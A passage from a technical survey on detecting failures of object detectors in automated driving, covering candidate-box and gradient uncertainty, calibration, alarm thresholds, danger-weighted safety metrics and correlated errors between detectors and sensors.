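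The comparison must leave out candidates for other objects, because otherwise every other correctly detected car in the image would count as a mistake. For YOLOv3, the method computes six gradients per box, from two layers and three parts of the training error, and summarises each with six numbers, such as its maximum and its length. This takes about as much computation as Monte Carlo dropout, but the boxes have to be processed one after another, whereas dropout runs can be done in parallel.

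The next table gives the AUROC of small models that used different inputs to separate correct from incorrect YOLOv3 boxes. The dropout statistics come from 30 runs.

| Inputs | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| Dropout | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| Gradients | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| MetaDetect and gradients | 0.952 | 0.886 | 0.985 |
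| MetaDetect and dropout | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.984 |
| All three | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.986 |

On KITTI, the candidate statistics were the best single source, and all the additional computation raised the AUROC by only 0.004. The additional computation helped more on everyday photographs, where dropout added more than gradients did. By contrast, Schubert and colleagues had found that ten dropout runs changed MetaDetect's AUROC by at most 0.001 on each of the three datasets. They suspected that their single dropout layer in each branch produced too little variation. Riedlinger and colleagues used 30 runs and trained their networks from scratch, so the two studies do not establish how much dropout adds in general.

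The small models also improved calibration. On KITTI, the average gap between the estimated probability that a box was correct and the observed share of correct boxes fell from 0.227 with the raw score to 0.028 with MetaDetect's statistics.

For KITTI's pedestrians, Riedlinger and colleagues replaced the score threshold with a threshold on the estimated probability. The test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. With no more than 50 of them missed, filtering by score left about 1,200 false positives, compared with 600 to 700 using gradients or dropout and about 450 using all three sources combined. If false positives and missed pedestrians counted equally, the plain score was slightly better, with about 350 errors in total. The small models therefore help most when a missed pedestrian is much worse than a false positive. They can recover only pedestrians for whom the detector produced at least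 a very low-scoring box.

### Raw spread against learned error bars

Feng and colleagues (2020) asked whether the spread of the candidates describes the size of the actual error. They compared several methods built on one camera detector, RetinaNet, which they trained on BDD. In some versions the network also learned to output error bars, that is, a variance for each box coordinate. The comparison used the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate, leaving out a constant, is

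(true value − estimate)² / (2 × variance) + ln(variance) / 2

Lower scores are better, and the measure heavily penalises boxes that agree closely but are wrong. Suppose an edge is 5 pixels off. If the method gives a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the score is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. If the candidate boxes nearly coincide and give a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels, the score is 1,250 − 2.3, or about 1,248.

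| Source of the uncertainty | mAP | Negative log-likelihood | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the candidates before NMS | 26.9% | 2,422 | 15.2 |
| Spread over dropout runs, after NMS | 28.1% | 2,807 | 2.5 |
| Learned error bars | 28.5% | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Learned error bars, candidates merged (BayesOD) | 28.7% | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Five networks with learned error bars, merged before NMS | 29.2% | 15.2 | 6.1 |

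Both methods that relied on spread alone were far too confident. Feng and colleagues point out that a variance estimate needs independent boxes, that the candidate boxes from one network are not independent, and that a single outlier can distort the estimate.

Their strict grouping threshold, an IoU of 0.9, may also have contributed, because it groups boxes 100 pixels wide only if they are offset by about 5 pixels or less. The evaluation covered boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7 with the ground truth, and boxes of the same width can meet that threshold while being off by almost 18 pixels.

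Learned error bars were much closer to the actual errors of correct boxes, but they hardly helped to find false positives. Only BayesOD's box uncertainty had a minimum uncertainty error clearly below 48%, where guessing gives 50%.

### New places and bad weather

Feng and colleagues also ran their BDD-trained detectors on KITTI and on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. For cars and people, the plain detector's mAP was 40.6% on BDD, 37.1% on KITTI and only 5.3% on Lyft. The measures of box uncertainty barely changed, even on Lyft. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because they evaluated only boxes that matched an object well, and those remained similar. However, the calibration of raw candidate spread fell from about as good as the best method on BDD to among the worst on Lyft. The class probabilities were less well calibrated on both unfamiliar datasets.

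The original studies of MetaDetect, LidarMetaDetect and the gradient method did not include an equivalent test. The small model was always trained and tested on the same data collection, so it could easily learn a rule that fails on other data. In fog, for example, many candidate boxes might score below the threshold, leaving a real car with only one box, like a typical false positive. Riedlinger and colleagues warn that a small model that misjudges confidence gives an automated car another way to fail, and they call for extensive testing under changed conditions before anyone uses the method in a vehicle.

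### Estimates for a whole dataset

The methods mentioned earlier for estimating mAP without labels measure a detector's accuracy over a whole collection of images, rather than assessing individual boxes as the methods in this section do. A manufacturer could use them to check whether a detector works worse in a new city.

*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) runs the detector twice on each image, the second time with some of its internal features switched off. It pairs the boxes from the two runs and averages their IoU over the whole image collection. A higher average IoU correlated with a higher mAP.

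Yoo and colleagues (2025) avoid the second run by using the candidates. For each kept box, they draw the smallest box that encloses all of its candidates. Consistency is the average of two values: the IoU of the kept and enclosing boxes, and the closeness of their centres. For each image, the software averages consistency over the kept boxes, with weights that count almost only those scoring below 0.5. A second value, reliability, is roughly the share of high-scoring candidates around high-scoring kept boxes. A linear formula then gives the estimate:

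estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

The weights come from labelled image sets. Giving low-scoring boxes more weight matters because close agreement around them is associated with lower mAP. Yoo and colleagues' estimate missed the true mAP by 8.2 percentage points when they used consistency alone and counted all boxes equally, and by 6.7 points with the weighting.

They tested the formula by fitting it on altered copies of all but one image collection and predicting mAP for the remaining collection. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, averaged over four detectors, when the altered copies contained artificial snow, fog, blur, noise and similar damage.

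| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the boxes | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Bounding box stability | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Consistency and reliability | 5.7 | 4.3 |

The two kinds of stability hardly correlated (0.05), and using both reduced the error for vehicles to 5.0. An error of about 5 points is still large when mAP in these sets ranged from nearly 0 to 40%. An estimate with that error could reveal a collapse like the one on Lyft but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

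The tests with artificial snow and fog are weaker evidence about performance in bad weather than they appear. When Yoo and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each level of image damage, the error rose from 3.6 points at the mildest level to 12.3 at the most severe, while the error for bounding box stability rose from 4.8 to 23.3. But they describe the test set as unaltered. If that also applies here, the result shows that a formula fitted on badly damaged images does poorly on clean ones, but not how accurate the estimate would be in real fog.

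### Comparing two detectors on one image

The Cumulative Consensus Score by Manoharan and colleagues (2025) has the narrower purpose of identifying which of two detectors does better on a given image. Each detector processes nine slightly altered copies of the image. For every box in one copy, the software finds the best-overlapping box in another copy and records their IoU, counting values below 0.5 as zero. It averages these values over the boxes, and then over all 72 ordered pairs of copies. The detector with the higher average is the more stable one.

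Manoharan and colleagues trained two detectors on Open Images photographs of cars and trucks and compared them on 1,000 KITTI images. They report over 90% agreement between this comparison and three measures that use labels: the F1 score, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found; a detection quality score (pPDQ); and the cost of correcting the boxes (OC-cost).

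| Measure | Images counted | Same winner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 178 | 166 | 93% |
| pPDQ | 71 | 67 | 94% |
| OC-cost | 149 | 136 | 91% |

The percentages leave out between 82% and 93% of the images. Manoharan and colleagues excluded an image as a tie if the detectors differed by no more than 0.15 on either the consensus score or the measure that uses labels. This removes near-ties, but also any image on which one detector was clearly better but the consensus score showed little difference. They chose 0.15 because it was the smallest margin at which most of the remaining contradictions had an understandable cause, such as missing labels. This probably makes the agreement look better than it would with an independently chosen margin.

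The nine runs took about 265 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. That is fast enough to compare an old and a new detector on recorded drives. In a moving car, the score would arrive late and would not show which box is unreliable.

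## Setting the alarm and testing whether it helps

To turn a disagreement score or an estimated error probability into an alarm, an engineer chooses a threshold above which the alarm goes off. A measure that ranks errors well makes the threshold easier to choose, but the alarm may still be unusable because wrong detections are much rarer than correct ones.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 detection in 1,000 is wrong, and an alarm flags 90% of the wrong detections but also 5% of the correct ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 detections at false-alarm rates of 5% and 0.09%.

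| | Detections | Alarms at 5% | Alarms at 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct | 99,900 | 4,995 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are real | | 1.8% | 50% |

If p is the share of detections that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Half of the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate f equals d × p / (1 − p), which here is 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. To reach that rate, the engineer would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 55 without losing any detections.

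Even then, the alarm might go off too often. A detector that reports 20 objects per frame at 10 frames per second makes 200 detections a second. A false alarm rate of 5% would then produce about ten false alarms a second, and a rate of 0.09% would produce about eleven a minute.

Published tests often include far more errors than a car would encounter. In LidarMetaDetect's test with CenterPoint on nuScenes, 81% of the boxes were false positives. With the same detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, 99% of the alarms in that test would flag real errors.

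### Choosing the threshold

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm in the example goes off falsely 55 times for every error it catches. That is acceptable if the car only saves the extra frames for later review, but not if it brakes each time, because that many emergency stops would make the car unusable.

If the alarm value is a well-calibrated probability of error, the costs determine the threshold. Let B be the benefit of catching an error and C the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worth raising when the probability of error exceeds

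C / (B + C)

If catching an error is worth 99 times as much as a false alarm costs, the threshold is 1%.

To set an alarm threshold for a raw disagreement score, an engineer can choose a limit on false alarms, collect the scores of correct detections from labelled drives, and pick the value that only the permitted share exceeds. In a recording with 99,900 correct detections and 100 errors, a limit of 0.09% allows about 90 false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate of the threshold. If the alarm caught 90 of the 100 errors, the measured rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because many of the detections show the same car in successive frames.

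### Why AUROC says little about rare errors

AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that are too high for use in a car. The next table shows how many errors an alarm catches at three acceptable false-alarm rates. It assumes that the alarm values of correct and wrong detections follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
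|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.97 | 84% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

MetaDetect's AUROC on KITTI was 0.972. If the alarm values for correct and incorrect detections followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm with that AUROC would catch only about a third of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Real alarm values won't follow bell curves exactly, so the engineer should measure the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for the car.

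### A fair test

A test that predicts how an alarm will behave on the road needs at least these rules:

- The engineer fixes the threshold, and every other setting, on data that the test does not use. The weights in Sahu and colleagues' stability filter appear to break this rule.
- Whole drives go into either the training set or the test set. If neighbouring frames end up on both sides, the small model can recognise a parked car that it saw half a second earlier.
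- The alarm competes with the detector's own score on the same data.
- The results include rates per object and per frame, because a low false-alarm rate per box can still mean frequent false alarms in crowded frames.
- A missed object counts as a failure, and the alarm gets credit only if it flags that object or its frame.

The last rule can change the result greatly. Suppose a street has 1,000 road users, and the detector boxes 900 of them correctly, misses the other 100 and adds 50 false positives. An alarm that flags 45 of the 50 false positives catches 90% of the errors if the test includes only reported boxes, but 30% if it also counts the 100 missed road users. Most of the results for individual boxes in the previous section, including MetaDetect's, cover only reported boxes.

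Disagreement between detectors can reveal some of these errors. If a second detector boxes 40 of the 100 missed road users and the monitor flags all 40, it catches 85 of the 150 errors, or 57%. Both detectors miss the other 60 road users.

### Two monitors tested on missed objects

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) follows most of these rules. Its monitor summarises the internal activations of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint over four frames, rather than comparing boxes, and estimates whether the detector has missed anything in the latest frame. A frame counts as a failure if at least one labelled road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car has no matching box within 3 metres. The training, validation and test sets contain different nuScenes scenes.

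Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 failed. The best version of the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the failures, it also flagged 75.9% of the good frames, so about 18% of its alarms were real, compared with 15% for frames picked at random. When set to catch 50% of the failures, it flagged 23.9% of the good frames, and about 27% of its alarms were real. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor only as a complement to other evidence.

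A baseline that treated a frame as doubtful if the detector's highest score in it was low did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this was because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to score high. A count of boxes would therefore have been a useful second baseline.

Their results also depend more on the choice of drives than on the random seed. Retraining the best version with different seeds changed its AUROC by only about 0.003, but it scored 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes. Even 0.704 may be slightly optimistic, because they seem to have picked the best version by comparing seven combinations of network layers on the test scenes.

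A monitor with a much higher AUROC can still leave many people undetected. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor to catch cases where people in camera images are missed. It compares the internal features of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects the image if the two are inconsistent. They set the threshold on separate COCO images to give a 5% false-alarm rate and kept it for all tests. The second row of the table averages over cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

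| Test images | AUROC | People found without the monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 0.929 | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Six unfamiliar kinds of image | 0.803 | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor noticeably helped on ordinary photographs, although the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. On the unfamiliar images, the detector missed almost two thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of about 85% for both kinds of image, which contradicts its own results.

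In the bell-curve table, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to catching about a third of the failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, which may partly explain the small gain. AUROC also counts each image once, whether the detector missed one person or ten. Rejecting an image doesn't find the people in it, so the car is safer only if it then takes some other action.

### Rejecting whole scenes

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, make rejection part of the detector's task. In what they call Self-Aware Object Detection, a detector either rejects an image or accepts it and returns calibrated boxes. For the driving version, they trained detectors on nuImages and tested them on three groups of images:

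- 45,000 road images from BDD, which the detector should accept.
- Copies of these with artificial fog, blur, noise and similar damage at three levels. The detector should accept the two milder levels and may reject the most severe.
- 110,000 images without any of the objects it was trained to find, such as wildlife and house numbers. The detector should reject these.

Oksuz and colleagues compute the rejection signal from the detector's own scores. They subtract each box's score from 1 and average the three lowest results in the image. With Faster R-CNN, this separated the first group from the third with an AUROC of 0.973. Averaging over all boxes gave 0.841, and summing over them gave 0.271, because an image can have up to 100 boxes and most of them are noise. A disagreement signal has to beat the best of these baselines.

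They had no unfamiliar images for setting the threshold, so they made some by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. This let them set the threshold without using the test images.

The overall grade is a harmonic mean of three values, so one poor value lowers it sharply. Box quality combines accuracy with calibration. All values are percentages.

| | Faster R-CNN | ATSS |
|---|---|---|
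| Accepting and rejecting the right images | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Box quality on ordinary road images | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Box quality on damaged road images | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| Overall | 43.0 | 44.7 |

Both detectors were good at rejecting unsuitable images but poor at detecting objects in the images they should accept. Faster R-CNN was better at rejection but had the lower overall score. In a separate test on everyday photographs, a better rejection threshold raised the rejection score from 83.2 to 87.7, but the overall score rose only from 39.1 to 39.7.

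The rejection test has limited relevance to driving, because a car will rarely encounter an image full of house numbers, and an ordinary detector that returned no boxes for one would do no harm. The test does not measure whether the detector would reject a street scene in which it had missed a pedestrian.

### Safety gained, hazard left, availability lost

An alarm can also be judged by what happens to the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. They compare the car with its monitor, the same car without it, and a car with perfect perception:

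- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- Availability Cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the car's hazard without a monitor. The engineer has to define safety and mission progress. If every undetected error lowers safety by one unit and every false alarm lowers progress by one unit, Safety Gain divided by the share of wrong outputs is the detection rate, and Availability Cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

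Guerin and colleagues use a driving simulator to show how much the definition matters. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the simulated car brakes if its camera detector places a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car when image contrast is too low or when detection boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, noise and other disturbances, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

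| What counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first count, the detector was wrong in 24.7% of cases, and the monitor caught three quarters of these errors with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. By the second count, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. It prevented half of these accidents, or about four, but also reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

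The loss is so large because a single alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If each frame had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, the car would stop after about 11 frames on average, but each run lasted 220 frames. The simulation probably exaggerates this loss, since a real car could slow down instead or start moving again. It also exaggerates the benefit, because the simulated car stops instantly. The figure of one half is very uncertain because there were so few accidents.

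False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their tests, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor that rejects a good site may leave only worse ones. The Safety Gain was 0.805 when they counted unsafe sites caught, but 0.108 when they compared the sites where the drone would land. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway poses a similar problem, which the pedestrian test did not include.

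### Weighting errors by danger

Using recorded images and giving more weight to dangerous errors takes less work than simulating every drive with and without the monitor. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, predict the positions of the car and all labelled objects over slightly more than the car's braking time. If a missed object comes too close in that period, they multiply the frame's score by a factor that depends on the likely injury: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

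Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in one KITTI scene to create a collision course. The detector found five of the nine objects with no false positives, but one of the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's path, so the safety score was 0. The weighting can also change which detector looks better. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

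Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replace these steps with continuous weights. An object's weight is the product of its criticality, which depends mainly on how soon it could collide with the car, and the likely severity of the collision, which they estimate from accident statistics. For a time to collision of T seconds, the criticality is

1 / (1 + e^(3 × (T − 2.5)))

This value is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. The most dangerous error then counts 16 times and the second most dangerous four times, so that many harmless successes cannot mask one serious miss.

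In one scene from Gamerdinger and colleagues, a car approached a junction and failed to detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles drew closer. The F1 score, which treats all objects equally, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The scene used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a trained detector, so it demonstrates the metric but does not show how often real detectors fail this way.

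There is some evidence that such weightings match human judgement. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion, Kar and Fidler compared standard metrics with one based on how errors affect the car's planner. When they disagreed, people sided with the planner-based metric 79% of the time.

These metrics rate detectors, but an engineer can use the same weights to test an alarm. Suppose a detector misses nine parked cars, each weighted 0.01, and a cyclist weighted 0.90. An alarm that flags the nine cars but not the cyclist has a detection rate of 90%. Weighted by danger, its detection rate is 0.09 / 0.99, or 9%.

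## Failures on which the detectors agree

Several detectors can miss the same cyclist or put the same false box around a shadow. Comparing their boxes does not reveal these shared errors, which limits how many failures any disagreement signal can catch.

### How often two sensors miss the same object

The most direct evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who compared a camera detector (StreamPETR) with a LiDAR detector (TransFusion-L) on labelled objects from nuScenes. The table splits the objects by distance from the car. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

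| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | Misses that disagreement would flag | "Neither" if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 50% | 21.3% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 82% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 63% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 50% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 28% | 47.9% |

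At least one detector missed 62.2% of the objects, and both missed 31.2%. An alarm that goes off whenever exactly one detector finds an object would therefore flag half of the objects that at least one detector missed. It would flag a much larger share of these objects close to the vehicle than far away, and a larger share for cars (52%) than for pedestrians (48%) or bicycles (42%).

The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%, and 31.2% were missed by both. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3%. Distance explains part of the excess, since both sensors perform worse on distant objects, but the excess also appears within every distance band. If misses were independent within each band, both detectors would have missed about 23.6% of all objects, using the number of objects per band implied by the published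 percentages. Distance therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between 21.3% and 31.2%.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a car in traffic. Many of the objects were far away or barely visible. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few laser points, for example, and a car may not yet need to react to them. Boxes that scored below 0.3 or were badly misplaced did not count as detections. A pedestrian's footprint is perhaps 70 centimetres wide, so a box of the same size placed 40 centimetres to one side falls short of the required IoU of 0.3. If the two detectors misplace their boxes in different directions, comparing the positions could still trigger an alarm, although the table lists the object under "neither".

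The split also depends on the detectors. Cao and colleagues tried weaker and stronger ones, and the "neither" share fell as either detector improved. Their labels cover only missed objects, so they do not show how often the two sensors share a false positive. The table also omits objects that the human annotators overlooked.

### When both detectors report nothing

Without labels, the overlap between the two detectors can make perception look far more complete than it is. Biologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times, and an engineer could try the same with detectors. Out of every 100 objects, the LiDAR detector found 60.2, the camera detector found 46.4, and both found the same 37.8. The camera detector therefore found 63% of the objects that the LiDAR detector found. If it also found 63% of all objects, the total would be about 74.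 The two detectors together found 68.8, so only about 5 objects would seem to be missing, when 31 were. The method fails because an object that one sensor detects easily tends to be easy for the other as well.

Agreement that a place is empty is therefore weak evidence at long range. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a road user is at a certain spot, and that neither detector produces false positives there. If both report nothing, the chance falls to

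0.1 × m / (0.1 × m + 0.9)

where m is the share of objects that both detectors miss. Within 10 metres, m is 0.052 and the chance falls to 0.6%. Beyond 50 metres, m is 0.583 and the chance only falls to 6%.

Cao and colleagues built a map that estimates what share of objects each detector would find at every spot around the car. It uses only distance, direction and the local density of laser points, so it works before either detector has returned a box. They used the map to weight the two sensors in combined detectors, which improved mAP by up to 1.3 percentage points. A monitor could use a similar map of joint misses to identify where an empty result is unreliable, but the map could not show whether a pedestrian is actually there.

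### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors trained on the same data have the same weaknesses. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, which differ considerably in design, both rarely detected small pedestrians because their training data contained few small objects. Comparing the two detectors' boxes would not reveal this weakness.

Mistakes in the labels also spread to the detectors trained on them. If annotators consistently leave out people sitting at café tables, every network trained on those labels learns to treat such people as background. A test set labeled by the same annotators would then count these misses as correct.

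Some scenes are hard for any detector. A child behind a parked van returns few laser points and covers few pixels, so detectors with different sensors, networks and training sets may all miss the child. Differences in design don't help much when the sensors receive so little information.

People can also cause shared errors on purpose by designing a printed pattern that misleads several networks at once. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor could fail to detect an input altered to fool both of its networks. LiDAR makes such an attack harder because a pattern on a jacket does not change the shape the laser measures.

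With labelled images, an engineer choosing which detectors to pair can measure their shared errors directly. Nagao and Machida define the coverage of error as 1 minus the share of results that all detectors get wrong, averaged over the images. In their example image of a person, a bicycle and a dog, the dog is the only object that both detectors miss, so the coverage is 2/3, and no rule for combining the two detectors can get more than two of the three objects right.

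### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem long before neural networks were common in cars. They ran several programs for one task and compared the outputs, assuming that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold.

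Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs, for which a thoroughly tested reference program supplied the correct results.

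Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results at the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which had been corrected and which other researchers had already used. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Half-hidden pedestrians are similarly hard for detectors, which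 often share training data too.

In two software experiments, researchers accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could not have noticed an error that both programs made. Similarly, a manufacturer that checks its detector on unlabelled drives by comparing it with a second detector cannot notice errors that both detectors make.

The experiment has limits. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers, which comparing their outputs would reveal. Supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that running several programs may still help, but that calculations that assume independent failures can overstate the benefit.

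### How correlated the errors of neural networks are

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) applied the same question to driving in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They measured the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two networks that each have error rate p,

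probability that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second network is wrong when the first is, p + ρ × (1 − p). When errors are rare, this is almost exactly ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the second network is therefore also wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, and comparing the two can expose little more than the remaining 40%.

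Even a weak correlation between two networks' failures makes joint failures much more common. If each network fails on one frame in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same frame once in a million frames. With a correlation of 0.01, this happens 11 times in a million, and with 0.4, about 400 times. The correlation between camera and LiDAR misses, calculated from Cao and colleagues' data, is 0.40 overall and rises from 0.16 within 10 metres to 0.51 beyond 50 metres.

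Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. They varied whether the two networks in each pair shared training images, architecture and the method of choosing initial weights.

| Training pictures | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

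Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training pictures helped, but the networks still shared most of their errors.

The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by the combined uncertainty of the two networks. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1 in the most confident group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Mislabelled pictures may account for some of this, because two good classifiers would both count as wrong on them. Even so, a disagreement alarm would find hardly any of the confident errors, and a check for low confidence scores would miss them too.

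Training networks to make different mistakes can lower their accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each network away from the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

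Errors were less correlated when the networks received different inputs. Five networks that each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average error correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same EMNIST letters. This supports using a second sensor, but the digits are a toy problem, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the result does not carry over directly to camera, LiDAR and radar.

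Proving that errors are nearly independent also takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that two networks fail together at most once in a million frames. If it can assume independence, it only has to show that each network fails at most once in 1,000 frames, which takes about 3,700 labelled frames per network without a failure. But to justify that assumption, it also has to show that the correlation between their failures is at most about 0.001. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, that takes roughly three million frames, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

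NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### Checking earlier frames and the second camera

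A monitor can sometimes catch a shared error by looking beyond the current frame. An early example is *Failing to Learn* by Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), which looks for missed cars in two ways:

- A tracker follows each detected car from frame to frame. If it predicts a car where the detector now returns no matching box, the software records a possible miss.
- In a pair of stereo cameras, the software uses the measured offset between the two images to transfer the boxes from the right image to the left. A transferred box without a match is also a possible miss.

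Trackers drift and detectors produce false positives, so many of these possible misses are not real. A small model classifies each one as real or not, using properties such as position, size and overlap with other boxes.

Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, the tracker and the sorting model only on images from a computer game and then tested them on KITTI. The table gives the average precision, which summarises how well the method separates real misses from false ones, with 1 being perfect.

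| Detector | Earlier frames, unsorted | Earlier frames, sorted | Stereo, unsorted | Stereo, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The two checks mostly found different misses. For RRC, the tracker check reported 1,335 and the stereo check 1,509, but only 493 were reported by both.

Perception as a whole improved less than these scores suggest. When Ramanagopal and colleagues added the recovered cars to the detector's output, RRC's F1 score rose from 84.0% to 87.5%, and Faster R-CNN's rose only from 80.2% to 81.0%. Average precision covers only the possible misses that the method proposes. If a detector misses 100 cars and the tracker proposes 40 of them, sorting the proposals perfectly gives an average precision of 1, even though the other 60 cars are still missed.

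The check on earlier frames can expose an object that two detectors both miss now if one of them found it a moment ago. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot help with an object that no detector has ever found. In their example, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector first finds it ten frames late. At ten frames a second, that delay is one second, in which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres.

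### Comparing the detector with an outside vision model

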